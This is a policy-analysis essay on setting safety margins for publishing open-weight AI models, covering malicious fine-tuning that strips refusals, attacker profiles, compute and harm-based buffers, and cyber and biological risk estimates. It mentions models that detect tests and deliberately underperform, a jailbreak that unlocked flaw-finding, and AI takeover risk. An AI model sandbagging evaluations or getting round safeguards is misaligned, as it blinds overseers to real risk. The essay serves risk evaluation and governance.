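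Many attackers have far fewer resources than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model's safeguards resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack on that scale may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. OpenAI's attacker could spend more than ten thousand times as much.

Suppose a model scores 50 as released. A hobbyist could bring it to 62 by removing the refusals, a well-funded team could train it up to 74, and a national laboratory could reach 84. The margin is 12, 24 or 34 points, depending on the most capable actor the policy considers. If the line is at 80, the developer may publish the model under a policy that considers hobbyists and funded teams, but not under one that also considers national laboratories.

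Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to specify the attacker before they begin testing, much as medical researchers register the analysis plan for a trial. The proposal describes an attacker by six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
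- financial capacity
- time horizon

Without such a profile, a developer could run a weak attack and decide afterwards which attacker it was supposed to represent. OpenAI describes its attacker's skill, infrastructure and money well, but leaves out how many people the attacker has and how long they are prepared to work.

The simulated attacker also has to match the threat that the threshold covers. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for novices, but no novice could have carried out OpenAI's fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has. A strong attack is still the right one to simulate, because novices can use a copy of the model that a skilled team has altered.

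Tse and colleagues think the danger from frontier open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes so much computing power and expertise. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit could not strip the safeguards from the largest Llama model on a machine with eight high-end AI chips, so they wrote separate code and fine-tuned a compressed version. As models get larger, the gap between stripped and released versions therefore grows, but fewer people can exploit it, at least until hardware gets cheaper.

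The most dangerous version of an open model could come from someone who means no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which others could build on. METR did not consider this case because OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker excluded it.

The number of attempts matters after fine-tuning, too, because an attacker can keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws offline might be able to make that many attempts. On a live system, so many failures would probably expose the attacker.

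A limit on messages can make a model look less capable than it is, just as a small budget can. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports results for 26 models on a security benchmark that normally has such a limit. When the models had enough turns to finish, the two best open-weight models matched or beat the two strongest closed ones, and one of them did so at less than a tenth of the cost. A test of open weights should therefore allow as many turns as an attacker could afford, which may be far more than the benchmark allows.

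### How much testing to ask for

A seven-figure training run is a heavy burden for a small developer and a waste of money for a model that is far below the threshold. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that evaluations should give meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden.

But most developers test too little. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing practices, mostly designed for closed models, overlook risks particular to open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria, and most met none.

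Developers could keep the testing burden proportionate by starting with the cheaper attack, which only removes the model's refusals. Suppose the threshold is 80 and the model scores 45 without refusals. If expensive training has never added more than 15 points to a comparable model, the worst version would score about 60, and the developer could reasonably stop testing. If the model scores 70 without refusals, the same gain would take it to 85, so the developer should either pay for the full attack or keep the weights private.

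The 15 points are the weak part of this plan, because too few developers have published the results of a full attack for anyone to say with any confidence what a typical gain is. Small developers could save a lot of money if large ones published their results.

### When the result is just under the line

Malicious fine-tuning reveals the worst version of a model that the testers managed to make, and someone else may make a worse one. According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tests that only feed prompts to a model put a lower bound on its worst behaviour. Modifying the model raises that bound, but it is still a lower bound. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning is one of many ways to alter a model, that safeguards which survive one attack can fail against another, and that trying every attack would take too many resources.

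Wallace and colleagues admit they may not have reached the maximum. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, although other researchers have improved results by having a model delegate tasks to subordinate agents. They also didn't train the model further on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

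Methods for getting more out of a model keep improving after a developer publishes its weights. Suppose the model's most dangerous fine-tuned version scores 78 at release, against a threshold of 80, and a year later better tools add five points. The model is now over the threshold, and the developer can't recall it.

Measurement error can have the same result even without new tools. If the score of 78 has a standard error of three points, the true score has roughly a one in four chance of being above 80. A rule that accepts any score below the threshold leaves no margin for either problem.

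There are similar doubts about hosted models. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that even after extensive evaluations it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

A developer who has attacked its own model hard can answer that it needs less of a buffer than one who hasn't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) offers a way to make this precise. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the chance that an attack brings out a dangerous ability if the model has it, and q<sub>0</sub> the chance that it seems to do so when the model lacks the ability. If the attack finds nothing, the odds that the model has the ability fall by a factor of

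(1 − q<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>1</sub>)

With q<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> = 0.1, the factor is nine. A developer who initially saw a 20% chance that someone could make the model dangerous would lower that estimate to about 3% if the attack failed. With a weaker attack, q<sub>1</sub> = 0.5, the estimate would fall only to about 12%. By the paper's calculation, a passive benchmark whose prompts each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the ability would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one run of the strong attack.

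This reply is right, but using it requires the developer to know q<sub>1</sub>. To estimate q<sub>1</sub>, testers have to measure how often the attack succeeds on a reference model known to have the ability. Even then, the estimate will be too high if the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss's biology scores rose a good deal, so the training evidently had an effect. Its cybersecurity scores hardly moved, which could mean that the model had little hacking ability left to draw out or that the training was poor. Wallace and colleagues favour the first explanation because gpt-oss had already had extensive general training. A developer could check whether the training was poor by hiding a known hacking skill in another model and seeing whether the same training brings it back.

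Testing with a stronger fine-tuning attack reduces the uncertainty about existing methods the testers might have missed, but it can't measure the effect of methods that don't exist yet. Even a developer that has run the strongest attack it can still needs a margin between the test result and the threshold.

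## How large a capability or compute buffer do proposals add?

Researchers use the term "buffer" for the gap between a model's score in testing and the score at which it would be dangerous. The buffer has to cover abilities that testers missed and abilities that people add after release through better tools, prompts and fine-tuning or by giving the model more computing power.

Suppose a policy sets its threshold at 80, and the most dangerous version of a model that testers could make scores 68. If the developer adds 5 points for testing errors and 10 for later improvements, the model counts as 83 and the weights stay private. Someone has to justify the size of those two additions. Few proposals give numbers, and most of those that do don't distinguish between hosting a model and publishing it.

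### Halfway to an expert

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) give unusually specific numbers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They distinguish a "substantial" lowering of the barriers to an attack from a "severe" one, in which a model brings a non-expert up to the level of a human expert. They set the threshold at "substantial" to leave some room before "severe".

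Their numbers are for trials in which some participants plan a fictitious attack with only the internet, while others also have the model. Experts then rate the plans. A model reaches the threshold if, at any stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- It raises the estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy or completeness of the plans by at least 25 points.
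- On other scales, it takes non-experts at least halfway to expert level, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

These rules can set different limits. Suppose non-experts score 20% without the model and experts score 60%. The halfway rule stops a model that lifts non-experts to 40%, whereas the 25-point rule allows any score below 45%. If experts score 90% instead, the halfway point is 55% and the 25-point rule is stricter. A policy that adopted these numbers would have to fix the type of rating before the trial, or a developer could pick the more convenient one.

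Raman and colleagues chose 25 points to match Anthropic's "Yellow Line", an early-warning level below the company's "Red Line" of expert performance. They call the recommendation provisional and don't derive it from an estimate of harm. So 25 points is an informed judgement, and other experts could reasonably have chosen 15 or 35.

Raman and colleagues say that a margin of safety is needed "especially for models intended for open weights release", but the 25 points and the halfway mark apply to every model. One could create a margin between hosting and open release by allowing hosting up to expert level and open release up to the halfway mark. Raman and colleagues probably don't want this, because they consider nearly all hosted safeguards unreliable and would leave them out of some thresholds.

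They also suggest a way to allow for small samples. A developer can compare the threshold with the average gain in a trial or, more strictly, with the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose a model adds 20 points on average, with a standard error of 4. The average is below the 25-point threshold, but the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 28, so the model fails the stricter test. With four times as many participants and the same average, the interval would shrink to about 16 to 24 and the model would pass. This part of the buffer has a clear basis, and a developer can shrink it by running a larger trial.

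A buffer can also be too wide. Raman and colleagues warn against treating any detectable gain as intolerable, because that would give developers a reason not to look for small ones. They also suggest it may make sense to draw a firm line earlier for weapons of mass destruction than for hacking, because physical defences usually take longer and cost more than software patches.

No score buffer helps much if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Raman and colleagues propose, with low confidence, treating a model as an intolerable risk once it can tell testing from real use at least 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. They admit that a deceptive model could hide this ability by answering at random.

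### An "appropriate" margin in the EU code

The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin from the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but it offers providers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must include a margin when it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to be "appropriate" and take account of:

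- changes in the sources of risk, such as abilities that improve after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's abilities, and the past accuracy of similar assessments
- safeguards that people might get round or switch off

The chapter sets no numerical margin. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must describe its margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, and must state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. That margin is at least easier to check than DeepSeek's L3 margin, which the company measures itself.

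A company could use the accuracy of its past tests to set the size of the buffer. Suppose it looks back at five earlier releases and finds that outsiders eventually got 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 points more out of the models than its own testers had. A 6-point buffer would have covered three of the five, and a 9-point buffer all of them. Five cases are too few to learn much about rare large misses, but they are a better basis for a buffer than a round figure. Open-weight models are particularly useful for building such a record, because any outside team can test them for as long as it likes.

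The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) exempted certain open-source models from its transparency section, but not those with systemic risk. Training Larch took ten times as many operations as the threshold, so publishing its weights would not exempt it from the safety rules.

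The chapter sets no separate margin for open weights, though its wording implies a wider one. It requires safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks to a degree that suits how the signatory releases the model, and anyone can carry out such attacks on published weights. It also lists withholding the weights at first as a possible safeguard. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the signatory may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Downloaded copies can't be recalled, so the original margin has to be wide enough that a recall is unlikely to be needed. Each signatory decides how wide that is.

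### What improvements after release are worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure what later improvements add. They expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement in a test score. If a model trained with compute C matches, with the help of some new technique, an unassisted model trained with C′, the gain is

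C′ / C

They calculated it for a range of techniques from other researchers' published results.

| Technique | Gain in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting it to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 |
| Having a second model rate 100 answers and choose the best | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 |
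| Training that second model on each step of the reasoning | About 8 | About 0.001% | 1 |
| Running the model as an agent that plans, remembers and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 | None | About 80 |

Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, so fine-tuning a similar model would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000. Many more people can afford this than can afford to train such a model.

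A developer that already tests its model with tools, step-by-step reasoning and a good agent program has counted most of these gains, so its buffer needs to cover only techniques that people have yet to invent. The gains therefore don't imply that its open model should sit at least five, or perhaps twenty, times below the dangerous level of compute. The most relevant entry is the training on each step, because researchers added it to a system that already had a second model choosing answers, and it still gave a gain of about a factor of 8.

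The individual numbers are also rough. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their method looks best, and where extra training compute hardly improves a score, any other improvement looks enormous when measured in compute. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers and taking the most common of many answers improved scores as much as multiplying training compute by more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests, but by only a little over 6 on two other science tests. Many gains are also limited to certain tasks. For example, a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with growing a virus. Davidson and colleagues suspect that several techniques together add less than the product of their separate gains, but they didn't have the data to check.

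They were writing about safety tests before any kind of release, and did not estimate these gains to set a limit for open weights. But they do argue that a developer that monitors its API may need a smaller buffer, because it can see people building risky extensions to a model and stop them. In the example with 5 points for testing errors and 10 for later improvements, a host that could block every dangerous improvement would need only the 5, so publishing the weights would require 10 points of extra margin. Real monitoring misses things, so the true difference would be smaller.

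Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which built a buffer into the pass marks for its tests. A model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold with an average success rate of 5%, if it succeeded 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest.

Anthropic presented these marks as conservative, and they look conservative for a hosted model. They are less cautious for a model that people can run as often as they like, because someone with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

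Any buffer also needs a threshold to be measured from. Anthropic had not settled on one for hacking in version 2.2 of its policy and dropped the category from version 3.0 in February 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. The company still tests for hacking ability, but without a threshold nobody can tell from the results how much margin remains.

### Why the run-time budget has to be fixed

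A model's score depends on how much compute it can use while it runs. AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, writes many candidate programs and submits a few. A version with 300 million weights that wrote a million candidates did better than a version with 9 billion weights that wrote a thousand, even though the larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. An attacker can therefore make up for a weaker model by running it longer.

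The same thing happens in simulated cyberattacks. Folkerts and colleagues tested AI agents on a 32-step attack on a company network, a test that Anterola and colleagues use as evidence of hacking ability. Success rose as the agents used more tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and did not level off, so the testers could measure a score for each token budget but not a maximum score.

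Testing a model with too few tokens can use up a buffer even if no one invents a new technique. Suppose each tenfold increase in tokens adds 6 points to a model's score, and the developer keeps a 10-point buffer. If its testers use a hundredth of the tokens that a serious attacker could afford, the measured score is 12 points too low and the buffer is gone on the day of release. A limit such as "below 70" therefore means little unless it specifies the number of tokens, as in "below 70 with 100 million tokens per task".

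The EU's safety chapter comes close to requiring this. Under it, signatories should match the methods of people who might misuse the model, including by adjusting run-time compute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), reported practice includes flexible token limits in hacking tests and counting the best of five attempts in weapons tests. Five attempts are a modest allowance, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, compared with 90% in 22.

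Budgets should also differ between hosting and publication, because a host's request limits don't bind someone who has the weights. If that person could afford a hundred times as many tokens as a hosted attacker could use unnoticed, the same model should be scored 12 points higher for open release in this example. The developer should also allow for falling prices, because people may use the weights for years.

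The size of this effect depends on the danger, because extra attempts help most when the attacker can quickly tell which one worked. A hacker finds out almost at once whether an attack program runs, but someone following a laboratory procedure may need weeks and scarce materials to learn that it was wrong. Running a model like Larch, whose danger lies in biology, for a thousand times as long might add little unless the model could also check its own answers.

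### From a compute buffer to months

A compute buffer can be turned into time, which makes it possible to compare it with a required delay. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at training compute C, and a policy allows publication only below C/b. Suppose also that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of f each year. After t years, the dangerous ability needs only C/f<sup>t</sup>. The buffer runs out when f<sup>t</sup> = b, which gives

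t = ln(b) / ln(f)

Davidson and colleagues don't estimate f, but their figures allow a rough guess. In 2021, researchers published a method in which a second model chooses among answers. A version that trains the second model on each step of the reasoning came out in 2023, and it improved performance about as much as using 8 times the training compute. A factor of 8 over two years is a factor of about 2.8 per year. The other columns show the results if the true rate is lower or higher.

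| Size of buffer (b) | f = 2 | f = 2.8 | f = 5 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 28 months | 19 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 27 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 20 | 52 months | 35 months | 22 months | 16 months |

A fivefold buffer could last more than two years or only eight months, depending on the yearly rate of progress. A buffer lasts one year when it equals that rate. At any given rate, each doubling of the buffer adds the same amount of time, about eight months if progress is 2.8-fold a year and under four months if it is tenfold.

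The rate of 2.8 comes from one technique on one mathematics test, so it is only a starting point. It covers improvements that people can make to weights they already have. Developers who train new models also benefit from better training methods, so the compute they need for a given ability probably falls faster. The formula also assumes steady progress, but techniques arrive in jumps, and a single discovery worth a factor of 20 would exhaust a fivefold buffer at once.

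A compute buffer is also harder for defenders to plan for than a twelve-month delay, which ends on a known date. The buffer ends when somebody finds the right technique, and defenders may learn of it only from an attack.

### Can compute stand in for danger?

The simplest way to apply such a buffer is to cap the training compute of open models. If the limit for hosted models were 10<sup>26</sup> operations and b were 10, developers could publish only models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup>. Larch's training compute would be ten times the limit for open models, regardless of its capabilities in biology.

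The main objection to a compute ceiling is that a large model trained on poetry and legal documents might exceed it and be harmless, while a small one trained on the wrong material might fall below it and be dangerous. Raman and colleagues say that intolerable risks don't necessarily require large training runs. They cite a case where researchers made simple changes to a drug-discovery model and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours, including some it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents.

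General-purpose models can get around a ceiling too. Microsoft researchers fine-tuned a small model called Orca on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT took about ten times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning was therefore enough to use up a tenfold buffer, and it needed only about 2.5% of Orca's original training compute.

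A fixed compute figure also goes out of date. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years, and want the Commission to consider updating the figure or using measures other than compute. Raising the figure makes sense for a rule meant to single out the most advanced models, but a rule meant to stop a fixed danger would have to lower it as training methods improve. If methods become eight times more efficient every two years, a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> today would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years to exclude the same abilities.

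The best reply is that developers know a model's training compute before training starts. A capability test needs a finished or partly trained model, and by then the developer has spent much of the money and may have promised customers the weights. Under a compute rule, a developer can see while planning that a model will probably be too large to publish, and choose a smaller one. Underperforming on a test also can't make a model's training compute look lower. Outsiders may also be able to check compute, because few organisations can afford the chips for the largest training runs. They would have much more trouble spotting the cheap improvements that people make after training.

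These advantages make compute a good way to decide which models need expensive testing, but it is a poor way to decide which ones a developer may publish. The AI Act already uses compute in roughly this way. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls under the safety rules, and a signatory's own risk tiers and margin then determine whether it may release the model. A developer could add a lower trigger for open weights, say at a tenth of the compute that triggers full testing of a hosted model. If the trigger caught a harmless model, the developer would pay for some tests and could still publish. Small specialised models would need a separate trigger based on their training data, such as data on dangerous pathogens or toxic chemicals.

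## Can the margin be calculated from expected harm?

Benchmark scores and training compute are only proxies for the harm a model might do. If developers could estimate the harm itself, they could hold hosted and published models to the same limit on harm and calculate how far apart the two thresholds should be. Anterola and colleagues have come closest to this. They estimate how much extra damage a model would do each year through a public API, then multiply by an exposure scalar for other forms of access. They aimed to put different companies' thresholds on a common scale, and they say the calculation should be used to inform thresholds but not to decide individual releases.

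### The cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues start with the harm that cybercrime does without AI. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this harm among ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled criminals to states. For each kind of attack, the expected annual harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success and h is the average damage.

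AI adds attempts and makes some of them more likely to succeed. Take phishing for passwords, with 80 million attempts a year before AI. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, that 12% of these would succeed, and that each success would cost $10,000:

80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 5,000 extra attempts, a 60% chance of success and $4 million in damage per successful attack, which comes to $12 billion. The 60% is based on Mythos Preview completing the simulated 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts.

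All ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the amount above which California's SB 53 treats damage as catastrophic. The comparison is loose, because the law's figure applies to a single incident and most of the $67.9 billion comes from a very large number of small ones. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what a public API allows (1 ÷ 67.9).

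| Form of access | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access for vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion |

On these figures, expected harm is nearly forty times the reference for a filtered API and more than a hundred times for open weights. Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about the public API, where expected harm exceeds $1 billion even with the lowest cybercrime baseline.

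Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the two lowest tiers of attacker, through phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms. By the paper's figures, a model that never completes the simulated network attack would still cause $49.9 billion of harm through a public API. Publishing its weights would double that to $99.8 billion, more than Mythos Preview causes through the API. A policy therefore could not equalize the harm from open and hosted models just by requiring open models to be worse at breaking into networks. They would also have to be worse at phishing, which does not require a frontier model.

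That may reflect the method more than reality. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion, and they call the large share for low-skilled attackers a modelling choice. They also get very different estimates of the chance that an attack on a large company succeeds. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives 8.4%, whereas the simulation gives 60%.

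The proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model reaches it when its rate of completing the whole simulated attack is distinguishable from zero over a fixed number of trials, each with 100 million tokens. The proposal has no separate threshold for open weights.

### Where the scalars come from

The ratio between open and hosted harm depends entirely on the exposure scalars, which differ by type of attacker.

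| Form of access | Low-skilled criminals | Fraud and small-firm ransomware groups | Gangs that attack large companies | Groups that use unknown flaws or attack suppliers | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Public API | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered API | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Trusted access | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 |

In principle, each scalar combines five things:

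s = A × C × T × D + L

A is how easily the attacker gets access, C is how much of the model's ability remains usable, T is how heavily the attacker can use the model, and D is the chance of escaping detection. L allows for leaks. The trusted-access row reflects that few petty criminals would pass an identity check, but a state can set up a front company.

The other rows are harder to justify. The filters supposedly work better against states than against amateurs, although skilled attackers should be better at getting round them. Open weights get a 2 for every attacker, although a professional team can do far more with them than a beginner. Anterola and colleagues call all the scalars uncited priors, meaning their own starting guesses. An auditor would have to replace them with measurements of how often false identities pass the checks, jailbreaks work and criminals take over customers' accounts,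 and of how well the company protects its weights.

Some evidence suggests that the filtered scalar is too low, at least outside cybersecurity. In a Scale AI study of novices who used language models for biology tasks, nearly 90% reported no meaningful barrier to getting information that could be misused. If filters barely hinder people, the scalar for a filtered API should be close to 1.

Anterola and colleagues also tried to apply their method to biological weapons, but found too little evidence to produce a number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate of how many people would attempt one, how many would succeed or how many victims there would be. No accepted test covers the whole process from choosing a pathogen to spreading it. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, where information is the main obstacle, while physical work and hands-on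 skill still limit the later stages.

Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. People who used Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the ratio rose to 1.97 with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so this could all be noise. The method doesn't yet give an answer for a model like Larch.

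### From scalars to months

Anterola and colleagues don't derive a margin from their scalars. The following calculation is an illustration of how one could.

Suppose that the harm a frontier model would do through a public API doubles every d months as models improve. Let t be the date at which the frontier reached a given model's level. A published model and a hosted one then do equal harm when

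s<sub>open</sub> × 2<sup>t<sub>open</sub>/d</sup> = s<sub>hosted</sub> × 2<sup>t<sub>hosted</sub>/d</sup>

Solving for the difference between the dates gives

margin in months = d × log<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>open</sub> / s<sub>hosted</sub>)

Take the groups that use unknown flaws, and suppose that d is 4. Open weights expose the world to four times as much harm as a filtered API (2 ÷ 0.50). Four is two doublings, so the margin is 8 months. Compared with trusted access, the ratio is about 44 (2 ÷ 0.045), or five and a half doublings, and the margin is about 22 months. The results for the other attackers are:

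| Attacker | Margin against a public API | Against a filtered API | Against trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled criminals | 4 months | 7 months | 44 months |
| Fraud and small-firm ransomware groups | 4 months | 7 months | 35 months |
| Gangs that attack large companies | 4 months | 7 months | 31 months |
| Groups that use unknown flaws or attack suppliers | 4 months | 8 months | 22 months |
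| States | 4 months | 9 months | 18 months |

The harm limit and the baseline both cancel out of the formula, as long as the limit is the same for hosted and open models. Raising the harm a society tolerates from $1 billion to $10 billion, or the estimated cost of cybercrime from $100 billion to $1 trillion, moves both thresholds but doesn't change the distance between them.

AISI found that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber ability, so requiring an eight-month lag would delay releases by one to four months.

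The doubling time for harm is the weakest input, because nobody has measured it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. If harm doubled that slowly, the margins of 8 and 22 months would become 16 and 44, because the same difference in harm would take longer to cover. But harm may not grow at the same rate as task length, since a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as harmful.

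The cyber estimate itself implies a faster rate. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never completed the simulated attack, a result that corresponds to about $49.9 billion of harm. The figure for Mythos Preview, released two months later, is $67.9 billion. That 36% increase in two months is equivalent to doubling every four and a half months.

That pace can't last under the paper's assumptions, though. Even if every AI-assisted attack on a large company succeeded, the total would rise only to about $80 billion. For harm to keep doubling, AI would have to increase the number of attacks or the damage from each. Anterola and colleagues think the number of attacks might rise sharply if AI agents can run them without people.

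The calculation also covers only one year. A host can retire a model after a year, but people may use published weights for much longer. If people used the weights for three years and the yearly harm did not fall, open release would do three times as much harm in total, which would add about six months to the margin.

### Which hosted service is the comparison?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, while trusted organisations kept using Claude Mythos, the same underlying model without them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In the illustration, the margin for open weights is 8 months relative to the public service and 22 months relative to the private one.

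The choice matters less if a policy begins with a fixed harm limit. That limit and the open scalar determine which models a developer may publish, regardless of any hosted service. The margins differ only because a developer may offer a more dangerous model to vetted customers than to everyone. If the hosted ceiling is the most dangerous model a policy allows on any hosted service, the wider margin is right.

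The choice matters a lot if a policy starts from what companies already host. A company whose most capable model is available only to vetted customers could point to its filtered public service and claim that eight months is enough. The calculation should take the capability level and the scalar from the same service. Combining the private model's capability level with the public service's scalar would let the company publish models that are far too dangerous.

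Scalars can also change suddenly. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using either version, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software flaws. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were citizens.

Suppose a jailbreak of this kind raised the filtered scalar from 0.50 to 0.90. The formula would cut the margin from 8 months to under 5, because hosting had become more dangerous. The developer should lower its hosted ceiling until it has fixed the filters and leave the open-release threshold where it was, rather than narrow the margin by publishing more capable models.

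### Expected deaths from biology

Anterola and colleagues gave no figures for biology, but Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research has made a rough estimate. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if such models existed only behind strong safeguards.

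Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought that open weights would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a worse pandemic. Greenblatt stressed the uncertainty, partly because one widely reported attack could inspire others.

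An expert survey gives a figure of broadly the same size. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 100,000 more expected deaths a year if such epidemics killed about 8 million people on average.

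The same experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders would together reduce it to 0.4%, removing almost 90% of the increase over the baseline. But the survey asked about the measures as a package, so nobody can use it to calculate a separate figure for open weights.

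When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Greenblatt estimated a much lower toll, perhaps 2,000 expected deaths, in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. Greenblatt gave the model a 25% chance of counting, in retrospect, as High on OpenAI's scale for these weapons, and gave a 35% chance to o3, the closed model that OpenAI had used as its main comparison.

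A 25% chance of 100,000 deaths a year is an expected 25,000 deaths a year, so the two estimates look inconsistent. They differ partly because the 2,000 covers only what gpt-oss added when people could already download similar models. Greenblatt said the number would be higher if OpenAI had been the only developer, or if the others had always been at least as careful. Greenblatt also thought that avoiding a race to the bottom depends more on considering the total risk from models of this ability than the added risk, because otherwise every developer can justify a release by pointing to the others.

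One reader replied that gpt-oss did well on benchmarks but poorly elsewhere and posed almost no risk. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, said that existing tests miss manual skills, such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample. This reader concluded that nobody really knows how much biological risk these models pose.

### Why Greenblatt still judged release net positive

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost of 100,000 deaths a year at $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that open weights could make up for that through ordinary economic benefits, which would require them to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1% more than hosting the same model would.

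The argument for release is that open weights could help prevent AI systems from taking control from humans. Greenblatt put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from this and other AI dangers at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights help because researchers outside the big companies can study a model's internals and retrain it freely, and because the public becomes more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thought these benefits would probably save more lives than would be lost to bioterrorism, and tentatively supported the release of gpt-oss for the same reason.

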